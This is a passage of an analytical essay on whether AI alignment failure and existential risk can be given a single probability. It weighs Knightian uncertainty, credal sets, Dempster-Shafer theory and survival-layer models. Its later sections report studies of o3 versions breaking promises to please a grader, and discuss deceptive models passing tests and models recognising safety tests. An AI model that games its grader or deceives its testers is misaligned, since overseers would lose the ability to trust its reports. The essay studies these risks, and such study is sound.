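Knight used the distinction to explain profit. An insurer with thousands of customers can treat fires as a regular cost, like rent. Businesses can't do this with the kind of uncertainty the manufacturer faces, and he thought this was why some of them make profits.

Alignment failure resembles the factory more than the fire, but Knight's view still allows someone to give it a 10% chance, because he didn't think that uncertainty stops people from having probabilities. He wrote that business people form an estimate and then estimate the chance that it is correct. He said that someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as if the two colours were equally likely. He also thought that an insurer's figure and an estimate differ only in degree, since nothing is entirely unique.

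Knight held that whether uncertainty can be measured makes no practical difference in an isolated case. Measurement helps people who face many cases, because their gains and losses tend to cancel out. He thought intelligent people almost never treat a case as isolated, and the one exception he allowed was a decision that risks someone's whole fortune or life. A decision that risks human extinction seems to fit that exception. If it does, Knight's view implies that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how people should act.

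Knightian uncertainty is a lack of a certain kind of evidence, whereas a credal set describes what someone believes. Someone with no comparable cases to learn from might have a credence of 0.1, a range of credences or no opinion. In *Knightian Uncertainty*, the cosmologist Andrew Jaffe gives the usual Bayesian response that probabilities are in people's heads and not in nature, so people can assign them even where no objective odds exist. He thinks events that nobody has imagined are a much more serious problem, because nobody can put them into Bayes' theorem.

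Keynes objected to numbers more directly, arguing in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some pairs of probabilities can't be compared, meaning neither is greater and they aren't equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, some philosophers see this as an early argument for credal sets, which can also leave two claims unranked. But Keynes thought of probability as a logical relation between claims, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted sets as a description of belief.

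*The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937) later gave examples of matters on which no scientific basis for a probability exists, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the time when a new invention will become obsolete. "We simply do not know," Keynes wrote. A credal set running from 0 to 1 comes close to representing this ignorance. But Keynes thought that uncertainty comes in degrees, and he called the weather "only moderately uncertain". *Risk and uncertainty* (Dow, 2019) explains that Keynes treated measurable risk as a special case and thought that people can still find grounds for belief without it.

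Keynes also wrote that people who don't know the odds act as though they had calculated them. They assume that the future will be more like the present than experience suggests, that current opinion sums up the prospects correctly, and that the majority is better informed than they are. Beliefs with such a weak basis can change suddenly. Someone who adopts the median answer from a survey of AI researchers may be deferring to the majority in this way. That is sensible if the researchers have separate evidence to pool, but much less so if most of them are also following one another.

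### Deep uncertainty

The term "deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use it for situations in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, at least one of the following:

- which models describe how the main forces shaping the future affect one another
- how probable the different values of the key variables in those models are
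- how good or bad the possible outcomes would be

Disputes about AI can concern models, probabilities or the value of outcomes. Growiec and Prettner think developers get only one try at alignment, while in a rival model of how a catastrophe develops, smaller disasters would bring in protective rules first. People who share a model may still disagree about the chance that a test will catch a deceptive system. People who agree on all the probabilities may disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe if AI systems governed humanity but left individuals free to run their own lives.

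A credal set can represent the first two kinds of disagreement if someone can write down the rival models. If one model gives catastrophe a probability of 0.30 and another gives it 0.05, a person who won't choose between them can include both probabilities in the set. Disagreement about values requires something more, such as a set of value scales.

The definition of deep uncertainty also covers disagreement within groups. Suppose one government is sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 and another is sure that it is 0.30. Each has a precise credence, but together they face deep uncertainty. The wide spread of published estimates therefore shows that AI policy involves deep uncertainty, but it doesn't show that any particular person should have an imprecise credence.

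Lempert and colleagues add that the distant future may depend on factors that are hard to imagine from today's experience. They recommend using computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, in the hope that one will be close enough to what happens, and then looking for robust strategies, which do reasonably well in most of them. This covers far more combinations of factors than a person could think through, but the computer can only combine factors that somebody has put into the model.

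### Unlisted possibilities and unknown consequences

Most discussions of probability concern uncertainty about which of several listed possibilities is true, such as whether alignment is easy or hard. *Types of uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2014) distinguishes this from three other kinds. State space uncertainty means not knowing how to list all the possibilities. Option uncertainty means not knowing exactly what an action would lead to, even if you know which possibility is true. Ethical uncertainty means being unable to put a precise value on an outcome.

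State space uncertainty has many names, including "unforeseen contingencies", "unknowledge" and "unawareness" in economics (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde 2016). Binmore's argument about large worlds relied on the same idea. Every member of a credal set assigns probabilities to the same list of possibilities, so someone who has never thought that a model might recognize its safety tests can't add that possibility by widening their range for "alignment fails" to 0 to 1.

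*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025) describes an imaginary case that shows how option uncertainty arises with AI. In 2030, a new safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Someone deciding whether to fund the technology could know exactly how hard alignment is and still not know whether funding it would save lives or lead to more deaths, since that depends on how governments would react to the loss of a city.

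In Savage's theory, every action has a definite outcome in each possible state of the world, so option uncertainty has no obvious place in it. Drechsler argues in her doctoral thesis that both option uncertainty and state space uncertainty are incompatible with his theory of small worlds. A Bayesian can reply that the states need to be more detailed. "Alignment is hard" could become two states, one in which the loss of a city would lead to a ban and one in which it wouldn't. This works for any reaction someone can describe in advance, but for reactions nobody has thought of, it turns option uncertainty into state space uncertainty, which is no easier to deal with.

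### Four ways to avoid disaster

Cappelen and colleagues estimate p(doom) by listing the ways in which humanity could survive. They count as doom extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they consider the next few thousand years. They describe four layers of protection:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
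- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one layer holds, so the probability of doom is the probability that all four fail. To calculate it, the paper multiplies each layer's chance of failing given that all the earlier ones have failed. It compares this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first to land heads saves everyone.

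| Chance that each layer holds, in the order above | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 21.6% |
| 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 47.9% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 65.6% |

The figure in the bottom row is 6,561 times the one in the top row. Cappelen and colleagues think the top row is unreasonably optimistic, because each layer faces serious difficulties, and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity would need to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to keep the total risk below 5%.

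The model can also use imprecise probabilities for the four layers without special difficulty. If each layer has between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding, the probability of doom is between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% as the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

The probability of doom depends as much on the number of layers as on the probability assigned to each. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Giving each premise an even chance produces a 25% probability of doom. Splitting each premise into two ways it could fail, and giving each of those an even chance, produces 6.25%. This is the same problem as the cube factory. It affects anyone who treats 6.25% as the natural answer for a person with no information, but it doesn't undermine Cappelen and colleagues' method, because they offer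 the even chances only as one example.

### Grossi's critique

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, asks what happens if the list of four ways to survive is incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues mention adding a layer for "other survival stories", but they leave this to the reader. If that layer also has an even chance of holding, the probability of doom falls by half, from 6.25% to 3.125%. If there are instead four unlisted ways to survive, each with an even chance, it falls to 0.39%. Grossi argues that nobody knows how many such ways exist, so nothing justifies a number or even a range for the extra layer. He concludes that people can give a probability of doom only if they assume something about what is missing from the list.

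His examples from the history of technology support the claim that lists are often incomplete. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to seek a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. Still, the conclusion is too strong for the model he is discussing. If the probabilities for the four known layers stay the same, adding unlisted layers can only reduce the probability of doom, so it would lie between 0 and 6.25%.

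That reassuring upper limit is suspect, because someone could lower it just by imagining more unknown safeguards. In a published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh also points out that a layer might hold without keeping humanity safe. Even if AI never becomes extremely powerful, its widespread use could gradually weaken political, economic and military systems until a shock brings them down, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. Suppose there is a 10% chance of doom in this way even when at least one of the four layers holds. The total probability of doom is then 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.1, or about 15.6%. Possibilities missing from the list can therefore move the estimate in either direction.

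Grossi also worries that unknown factors could change how the listed layers affect one another. His example is the effect of alignment on oversight. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseers are aligned. He therefore divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, so he lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25%. This raises the probability of doom from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is an increase of 50%.

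The assignments behind it also conflict. Grossi assumes that oversight by aligned AI always works if alignment succeeds and never works if alignment fails, so it must have the same probability of working as alignment has of succeeding, which is 50% in cases where both plateaus fail. Grossi also assumes that this kind of oversight accounts for only half of the total probability that oversight works. That total would then be 100%, and the probability of doom would be 0. If the total is instead 50%, oversight by aligned AI accounts for all of it, so no oversight works when alignment fails, and the probability of doom is 12.5% rather than 9.375%.

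The original model already accounted for the overlap, because its 50% for oversight was the chance of success given that alignment had failed. Halving it counts the failure of alignment twice, as does Grossi's later figure of 10.4%, which also excludes oversight that depends on banning powerful AI. His point is still useful as a warning. Someone who gives oversight an even chance may be picturing a world with trustworthy AI overseers, and should choose a lower figure on realizing that the estimate is meant for a world without them.

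Grossi's other example is a better case of option uncertainty. After a serious accident, governments try to ban powerful AI, and research funding dries up. Someone builds it anyway, and by then the methods for overseeing it are out of date. He compares this to nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents arguably slowed the development of safer reactors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the technical plateau and alignment each have an even chance of holding, and oversight has a 50% chance of working if nobody attempts a ban but only 30% after an attempt that fails. Without an attempt, the probability of doom is 12.5%. Attempting a ban that has an even chance of succeeding reduces it to 8.75%, but attempting one that has only a 20% chance raises it to 14%. Assigning a single probability to each layer hides this effect, although ordinary conditional probabilities can describe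 it once somebody has thought of it.

### Catch-all hypotheses and errors in the model

Bayesians usually deal with an incomplete list of hypotheses by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list. They can give it a probability, but they also need to know how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that alignment is easy, 0.3 that it is hard in a familiar way and 0.1 that the truth is something else. Testers then find that a new model deceives them. The person thinks this had a 0.2 chance if alignment is easy and a 0.6 chance if it is hard in the familiar way, but they have no idea how likely it was if the truth is something nobody has described.

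If deception was impossible on the catch-all hypothesis, the credence in "hard in a familiar way" rises to 0.60. If it was certain, that credence rises only to 0.45, and the catch-all goes from 0.1 to 0.25. In both cases, "hard in a familiar way" goes from half as likely as "easy" to one and a half times as likely. People can therefore learn which of their listed hypotheses the evidence favours without deciding anything about the catch-all. This fits Grossi's suggestion that probabilities should be conditional on what the list leaves out. Such comparisons are enough for many scientific purposes, but not for someone who needs to know the overall chance of disaster.

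Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a related method in a 2010 paper on unlikely but extremely harmful events. They recommend averaging over the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong:

P(doom) = P(model is sound) × P(doom, if it is sound) + P(model is flawed) × P(doom, if it is flawed)

The most optimistic row of the table gives a 0.01% probability of doom. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the four-layer model is badly flawed, and a 10% chance of doom if it is. The total is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1%, a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. For someone who starts at 6.25%, the same correction gives about 6.6%. Model error therefore matters most to people who claim that the risk is tiny, since even a small chance of a mistake can add much more risk than they calculated.

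Critics can fairly say that the probability of doom if the model is flawed is no easier to justify than the number it is supposed to correct. But a person who refuses to give that probability can still work out limits. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, the optimist's total runs from about 0.01% to 10%, and the total for someone who starts at 6.25% runs from about 5.6% to 15.6%. Each range is about 10 percentage points wide because the model is given a 10% chance of being flawed. This answers Grossi's claim that not even a range is available, as long as people can say roughly how often models like this one turn out to be wrong. They have very few past cases for judging a long-range model of AI.

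### Belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that measures ignorance directly. It divides a total of 1 into the support for a claim, the support against it and a remainder that supports neither. The claim's Belief is the support for it, and its Plausibility is 1 minus the support against it. The gap between the two is the amount of ignorance. Lohn recommends these measures for AI risk and applies them to the six-sided die with three hidden faces.

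| Question about the next roll | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How confident can one be in a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | One face certainly has a star |
| How probable is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible faces has a star |
| How plausible is a star? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two faces certainly have none |

Lohn describes the evidence with three numbers: in this case, 1/6 for support for a star, 2/6 for evidence against it, and 3/6 for ignorance. He thinks asking experts only for a probability mixes the three together. An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might have strong evidence both ways, or almost none.

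As a description of someone's evidence at one time, Dempster-Shafer theory differs less from credal sets than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for any assignment of Belief there is a set of probability functions whose lowest values match it. For the die, these functions give probabilities from 1/6 to 4/6. Dempster and Shafer added a way to combine separate bodies of evidence.

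Lohn illustrates the combination with two witnesses. Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, while Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. The chance that only Mrs. Peacock is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, that only Miss Scarlett is reliable is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and that neither is reliable is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The other 0.60 is for both being reliable, which is impossible because they contradict each other, so Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest to add up to 1. That gives a Belief of 0.50 that Mustard is guilty and 0.375 that Plum is, with 0.125 left over as ignorance.

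The same rule can combine two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Suppose neither assigns any weight to ignorance, so their evidence is [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards it, which leaves a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042. Ronald Yager's rival rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

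Lohn also tries other readings of the same two estimates. In one, the experts have evidence for catastrophe but none against it, so whatever probability they don't assign to catastrophe is treated as ignorance. In another, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so most of each estimate is treated as ignorance.

| How the analyst reads "15%" and "20%" | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
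|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Belief in catastrophe ranges from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on choices that the experts' figures don't determine. Lohn's answer is to ask the experts directly how strong the evidence is on each side, and he acknowledges that having several rules that give different results is an important shortcoming.

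Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into a 4.2% probability of catastrophe. It treats any figure below 50% as evidence against catastrophe, so the two estimates reinforce each other. A Bayesian who starts from 50% and regards the experts' evidence as independent gets the same answer, but few people would start from 50%. If both experts originally gave catastrophe a 1% chance, and separate discoveries raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability is about 81%. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives about 17% here. The most important things to find out about the two experts are therefore what they believed before and whether they learned from the same sources, and Dempster's rule takes neither into account.

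### Turning ignorance back into a probability

Lohn converts his three numbers into a probability by dividing the support for catastrophe, C, by the support on both sides, C + N. For the die this gives (1/6) / (3/6), which is the expected 1/3. He then considers the "concerned" group that gave extinction a 25% chance. Their evidence could be [0.25, 0.75, 0] if they know all they need to, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if they know almost nothing. The formula gives 0.25 in both cases.

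This conversion assumes that the unknown part of the evidence would resemble the known part. That is a reasonable guess for the die, where half of the faces are visible. But with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it projects a ratio found in 0.4% of the evidence onto the remaining 99.6%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two sides instead gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.50. A footnote in Lohn's brief describes ignorance as equivalent to a prior of 0.5, which fits this second answer better. Combining the same three numbers with an even prior by Dempster's rule also gives about 0.50.

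The choice affects one of Lohn's main examples, which shows that this group and the sceptics could have equal Belief in catastrophe despite the 250-fold gap between their probabilities. The concerned group's evidence might be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. If both groups split their ignorance evenly, their probabilities would be about 0.50 and 0.25, which differ only by a factor of two. Lohn is right that we can't tell from a probability how much ignorance lies behind it. But deriving a probability from the three numbers requires agreement on how to treat the ignorance, and defenders of single numbers and defenders of ranges disagree about that.

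### The objections of Zadeh and Pearl

Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, showed that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule discards the combinations of diagnoses that conflict, which carry 99.99% of the total weight. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so the rule concludes that the patient certainly has one.

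Multiplying the doctors' probabilities in the ordinary way gives the same result, so a defender of Dempster's rule can blame the doctors for ruling out each other's diagnosis. If each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour only 1.5%. Yager's rule avoids the absurd result even without this change, because it assigns nearly all the weight to ignorance. The example is a good reason not to use Dempster's rule on experts who disagree sharply and claim to be certain, and some well-known experts on AI risk come close to doing both.

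The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected that Belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. Lohn cites Pearl when he warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability. In the murder case, for example, suppose Mrs. Peacock dislikes Colonel Mustard, and when she is unreliable she is three times as likely to accuse him as she would be if she picked a suspect at random. The probability that he is guilty then lies between 0.25 and about 0.44. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.50, which is above this range, because it doesn't account for how unreliable witnesses choose whom to accuse.

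Pearl nevertheless praised belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". People can use that language without adopting any rule for combining experts' judgments. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. One expert who says "10%" might report good evidence against a catastrophe and a little for it, while another might report hardly any evidence either way. The second expert's figure would probably change much more after a year of alignment research, but a policymaker who heard only "10%" from both couldn't know that.

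## Does the evidence on alignment difficulty support a single probability?

"Alignment fails" can mean that a model breaks a rule in one test, or that people permanently lose control of their future. People know far more about some of these claims than about others, so a single number may suit some of them and not the rest. Five questions help to compare the evidence:

- Are there similar past cases? Counting them gives a starting figure that people with different opinions can accept.
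- Is there a theory from which odds follow? There is one for a fair die.
- Are the possibilities listed? Unlisted ones can push an estimate up or down, as they did with the four layers of protection.
- Does the probability depend on what people do about it? If so, a forecaster also has to predict the response.
- Is the claim well defined? Otherwise, two people who give different numbers may not disagree.

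The table applies these questions to four claims. An asteroid impact is unrelated to alignment, but it is a useful comparison because scientists can estimate its probability even though they have never recorded an impact of that size.

| | A huge asteroid hits Earth this century | A current model's failure rate on a fixed test | A developer's next model passes its alignment tests | Systems far more capable than people can be aligned with the methods then available |
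|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases? | Thousands of smaller impacts | Hundreds of runs of the same test | A few, with changing models and tests | None |
| Theory that gives odds? | Yes | Only statistics needed | The beginnings of one | No |
| Possibilities listed? | Yes | Yes | Results yes, causes only in part | No |
| Depends on what people do? | Only if they can deflect it | No, if model and test stay the same | Yes, heavily | Yes, heavily |
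| Well defined? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer fixes the pass mark first | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why the risk from asteroids is easier to estimate than most other threats to humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. They can also use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The estimate becomes much less certain once it includes human behaviour. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that people would deflect the asteroid.

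Defining a claim precisely enough to check often makes it less relevant to what people want to know. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecasters' combined answer was 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they thought too weak to matter for policy. Alignment has the same problem. Anyone can check whether a model passed a developer's tests, but people want to know whether it will do what they intend when nobody is testing it. The claim that AI "far more capable than people" "can be aligned" also doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or for how long.

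### Past cases and theory

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the probability that AI causes human extinction, but most of their argument applies equally to aligning very capable systems. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

Past cases work well for car insurance, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers' records the insurer uses. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no choice of comparison is simply correct, but they think extinction from AI is much further from anything in the record than a Greek exit was. People have compared it to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution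 and accidents that killed many people, but we can't learn much from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can support a precise probability without past cases. Sherlock Holmes calculates that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he knows the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain. Even if that assumption is right, it has no bearing on whether people could control the AI.

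Narayanan and Kapoor regard a probability as a guess when there are no past cases or theory to base it on. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold spread, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Forecasters with better track records on other questions might give better estimates, but that depends on whether their accuracy carries over to this one.

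Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of unprecedented events to justify costly restrictions, because a government owes its citizens reasons that they can examine. They don't object to such probabilities in principle, or to researchers and companies using them. They think the evidence could improve, though they don't expect it to. Like Gold's objection to publishing such numbers, theirs leaves people free to hold a private credence. It also doesn't favor ranges over single probabilities, since a government that restricted AI because the risk was "2% to 60%" would have to justify both figures.

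### Defences of a number

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. In an older essay, which titotal discusses, Alexander argues that even made-up statistics can improve a decision. For example, most people would say they don't know the population of Tanzania, but they do know that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and giving an estimate contributes some of that knowledge to the discussion.

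This is a good argument against saying nothing, but a weaker one for giving a single number, because someone who answers "between ten thousand and a billion" also contributes what they know, with less risk of misleading anyone. titotal adds that a made-up number will probably be a poor one. An estimate of Tanzania's population can only be so far off, since no country has 20 billion people, but the probability of a catastrophe could be one in ten or one in ten billion.

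A product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that different people understand a word like "negligible" very differently. The reply added that numbers also show how two people would respond to the same news. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack relying on AI will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. When the attack happens, the sceptic raises their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand, while the worried person raises theirs only to 10.2%.

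The sceptic's numbers break the rules of probability. The new credence must equal the old credence in "catastrophe and attack" divided by 0.01, the old credence in an attack. The old credence in both can't be more than one in a million, so the new credence can't be more than one in 10,000. But the mistake helps the product manager's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had moved from "negligible" to "small". Numbers help us check whether a person's opinions are consistent. This check doesn't require evidence for the starting figure, and someone with a credal set can run it on every member.

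titotal's other reasons for expecting large errors concern how people arrive at their figures.

In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Experts may be less suggestible, but the wording of the question largely determined at least one answer in each pair.

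Modesty can also mislead people. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid overconfidence, gives a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at least a 5% chance. Geologists' figures imply about 1 in 14,000, so even 5% is about 700 times too high. People who know little about alignment make the same mistake if they treat their ignorance as a reason for a moderate probability.

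Extrapolation can mislead even when there is plenty of data. Researchers who catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how often attacks that deadly occur. Extending that relationship to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years, a figure that titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The data cover death tolls across about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the slope on a log-log plot is wrong by 1, the answer is wrong by a factor of ten million, and the measured slope varied by more than 1 over the period studied.

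When a forecaster multiplies several probabilities, the errors in them multiply too. Suppose there are six probabilities, each typically wrong by a factor of two. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5 if the errors are unrelated, because some cancel out, but by a factor of 64 if they all lean the same way. titotal gives the example of Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by giving him a 50% chance at each of six stages. Silver's mistake was probably to overlook how much success at one stage made success at the next more likely.

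This shows that a person who feels confident of "10%" has little reason to trust that feeling, because a different question might have produced a very different number. It doesn't prove that a careful person can't have a precise credence.

### When the forecast depends on the response

Astronomers can tell a government how likely an asteroid is to hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader argued that AI has no such baseline. Climate scientists can describe a world in which companies make no effort to cut emissions, because a company gains little by cutting its own. But an AI company that didn't care whether its systems followed instructions would have a bad product. AI companies therefore do some alignment work as part of ordinary business, and nobody can say exactly where that work ends and extra precautions begin.

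Probabilities can still be useful for AI risk, because people can give a separate one for each course of action. In a hypothetical case, alignment has a 40% chance of failing without a large research programme and a 10% chance with one. A forecaster who thinks the programme has a 75% chance of going ahead would publish an overall risk of 17.5%. If the government decided that 17.5% was tolerable and cancelled the programme, the risk would rise to 40%.

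Sometimes no published figure can be right. Suppose the government will fund the programme only if the published risk is at least 20%. If the figure is below 20%, the programme isn't funded and the risk is 40%, so the figure was too low. If the figure is 20% or more, the programme is funded and the risk is 10%, so the figure was too high. With a more gradual response, a published figure could be right. For example, if the chance of funding equalled the published risk, a figure of about 31% would be correct.

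Publishing both conditional figures, 40% and 10%, avoids the difficulty. A range from 10% to 40% would be a poor substitute, because readers would take it as a sign of ignorance, when the government can choose which of the two figures applies.

Recent experiments suggest that effort can greatly reduce the alignment failures that people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced each problem and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In an OpenAI study reported by The Decoder, adding a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness improved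 a model's results on 44 of 53 benchmarks.

A forecast about a developer's next model therefore has to include a guess about how much of this work the developer will do. The results are harder to apply to systems far more capable than people. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that have public benchmarks, so they could use an objective score to judge whether a method worked. They contrast this with tasks that people can't reliably supervise, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

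### Reward-seeking in o3

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn reward-seeking, which means doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that forced a choice between finishing the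 work and keeping an explicit promise.

The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty therefore roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 later on. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. Later versions again sided more with the grader against users or leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that later versions simply respond more to any document they read.

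These were unfinished versions of o3 without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. This counts against treating reward-seeking as a fixed consequence of reinforcement learning, though it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in many ways.

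Extending the finding to far more capable systems requires assuming that developers will still train them in a similar way and that safety training won't remove the tendency. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow, because pleasing the grader works on many different tasks. Even if it does, the consequences are uncertain. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes reward-seekers as safer in many ways than AIs that secretly plan to take control, since many of them would be satisfied with little and they generally don't share a goal. It still predicts that they will pose an enormous risk once they are vastly more capable than people.

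Reward-seeking also affects how much anyone can learn from a passed test. For example, a credence in alignment failure might range from 0.02 to 0.60, and a well-aligned model might pass a test 95% of the time. If a badly aligned model passes only half the time, a pass lowers the range to about 0.01 to 0.44. If a badly aligned model can work out what the grader wants and also passes 95% of the time, a pass leaves the range unchanged. The evidence from tests is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about which case applies, and that assumption becomes harder to check as models get better at recognizing tests.

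### Theories of how traits spread

A theory of training could eventually support probability estimates about alignment, as physics does for asteroid impacts. Several groups published early versions in late 2026, mostly borrowing from the mathematics of evolution. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups. Researchers still argue mostly in qualitative terms about how traits spread, and these measurements give them a shared way to compare and test their arguments.

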